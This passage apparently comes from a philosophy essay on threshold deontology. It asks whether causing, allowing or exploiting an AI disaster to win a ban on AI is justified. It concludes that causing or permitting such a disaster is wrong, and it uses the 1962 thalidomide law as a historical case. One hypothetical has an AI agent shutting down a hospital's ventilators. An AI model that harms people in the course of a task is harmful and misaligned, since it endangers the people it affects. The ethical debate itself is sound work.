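The alternative is to require good evidence that the catastrophe is coming, that the harmful act will probably prevent it, and that nothing less harmful would work. This limits the exception to real emergencies, but strictly requiring that the act will probably succeed can also give the wrong answer. If killing one person had a 40% chance of saving everyone on Earth, it would seem strange to refuse because the act would probably fail. A sensible threshold deontologist might therefore accept lower odds when the harm is small and insist on much better odds when it is large. Setting those odds still requires judgement, and people convinced that a catastrophe is near may judge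 badly.

### Causing, permitting and using a disaster

Causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people would need the strongest justification, and the evidence for it is far too weak. Nobody can show that a catastrophe is coming, that this disaster would lead to an effective ban, or that the ban would last. There are also other ways to seek a ban, including public argument, closed demonstrations and evidence from past incidents. Sterri and Skjelbred consider explicit accident leveraging closer to terrorism than automation is, and the comparison clearly fits someone who arranges the accident. A rule that let private individuals kill whenever they judged the danger high enough would put everyone at serious risk.

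Declining to prevent a disaster is harder to judge than causing one, because people have different duties. A researcher who campaigns for a ban instead of developing safeguards isn't abandoning any particular victim. Nobody can do every kind of useful work, and the campaign may save more lives. It is different if the same researcher discovers that an agent will shut down a hospital's ventilators next week and keeps quiet because the deaths would help the campaign. Many deontologists think it is less wrong to let people die than to kill them, so a smaller benefit may be enough to justify keeping quiet. But the deaths would be almost as certain as if the researcher had caused them, and the political benefit would be just as doubtful.

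A developer has even less excuse, since its own product would kill people. The people who control the safety technology in the Crucial Scenario should therefore use it. If the city has 100,000 inhabitants and the other numbers from the example stay the same, letting it be destroyed would save only 200 expected lives for each person killed. Losing a whole city might be much more likely to produce a ban than a disaster a tenth of the size, but a defender of the scenario would need evidence strong enough to justify abandoning 100,000 people whom the developer could certainly save.

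Making use of a disaster that nobody wanted does not break any rule against killing, because the harm has already happened. It may even be a duty, since ignoring the evidence could lead to more deaths. But campaigners should describe the cause honestly, even if the true explanation is duller and helps them less. *AI Survival Stories* recommends holding the whole industry responsible rather than a few bad actors. That is fair when companies share the same dangerous practice, but unfair to a company that took the precautions its rival neglected.

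People can prepare to use a disaster while still trying to prevent it, just as hospitals plan for plane crashes without hoping for one. Senator Estes Kefauver had worked for years on a bill to regulate drug companies, but it had stalled before the thalidomide story became widely known in the United States in 1962. Congress passed a stronger version within months, even though Frances Kelsey had succeeded in keeping the drug off the American market. Newspapers could report both the injuries abroad and how close the United States had come to the same disaster, and Kefauver already had a bill that Congress could strengthen.
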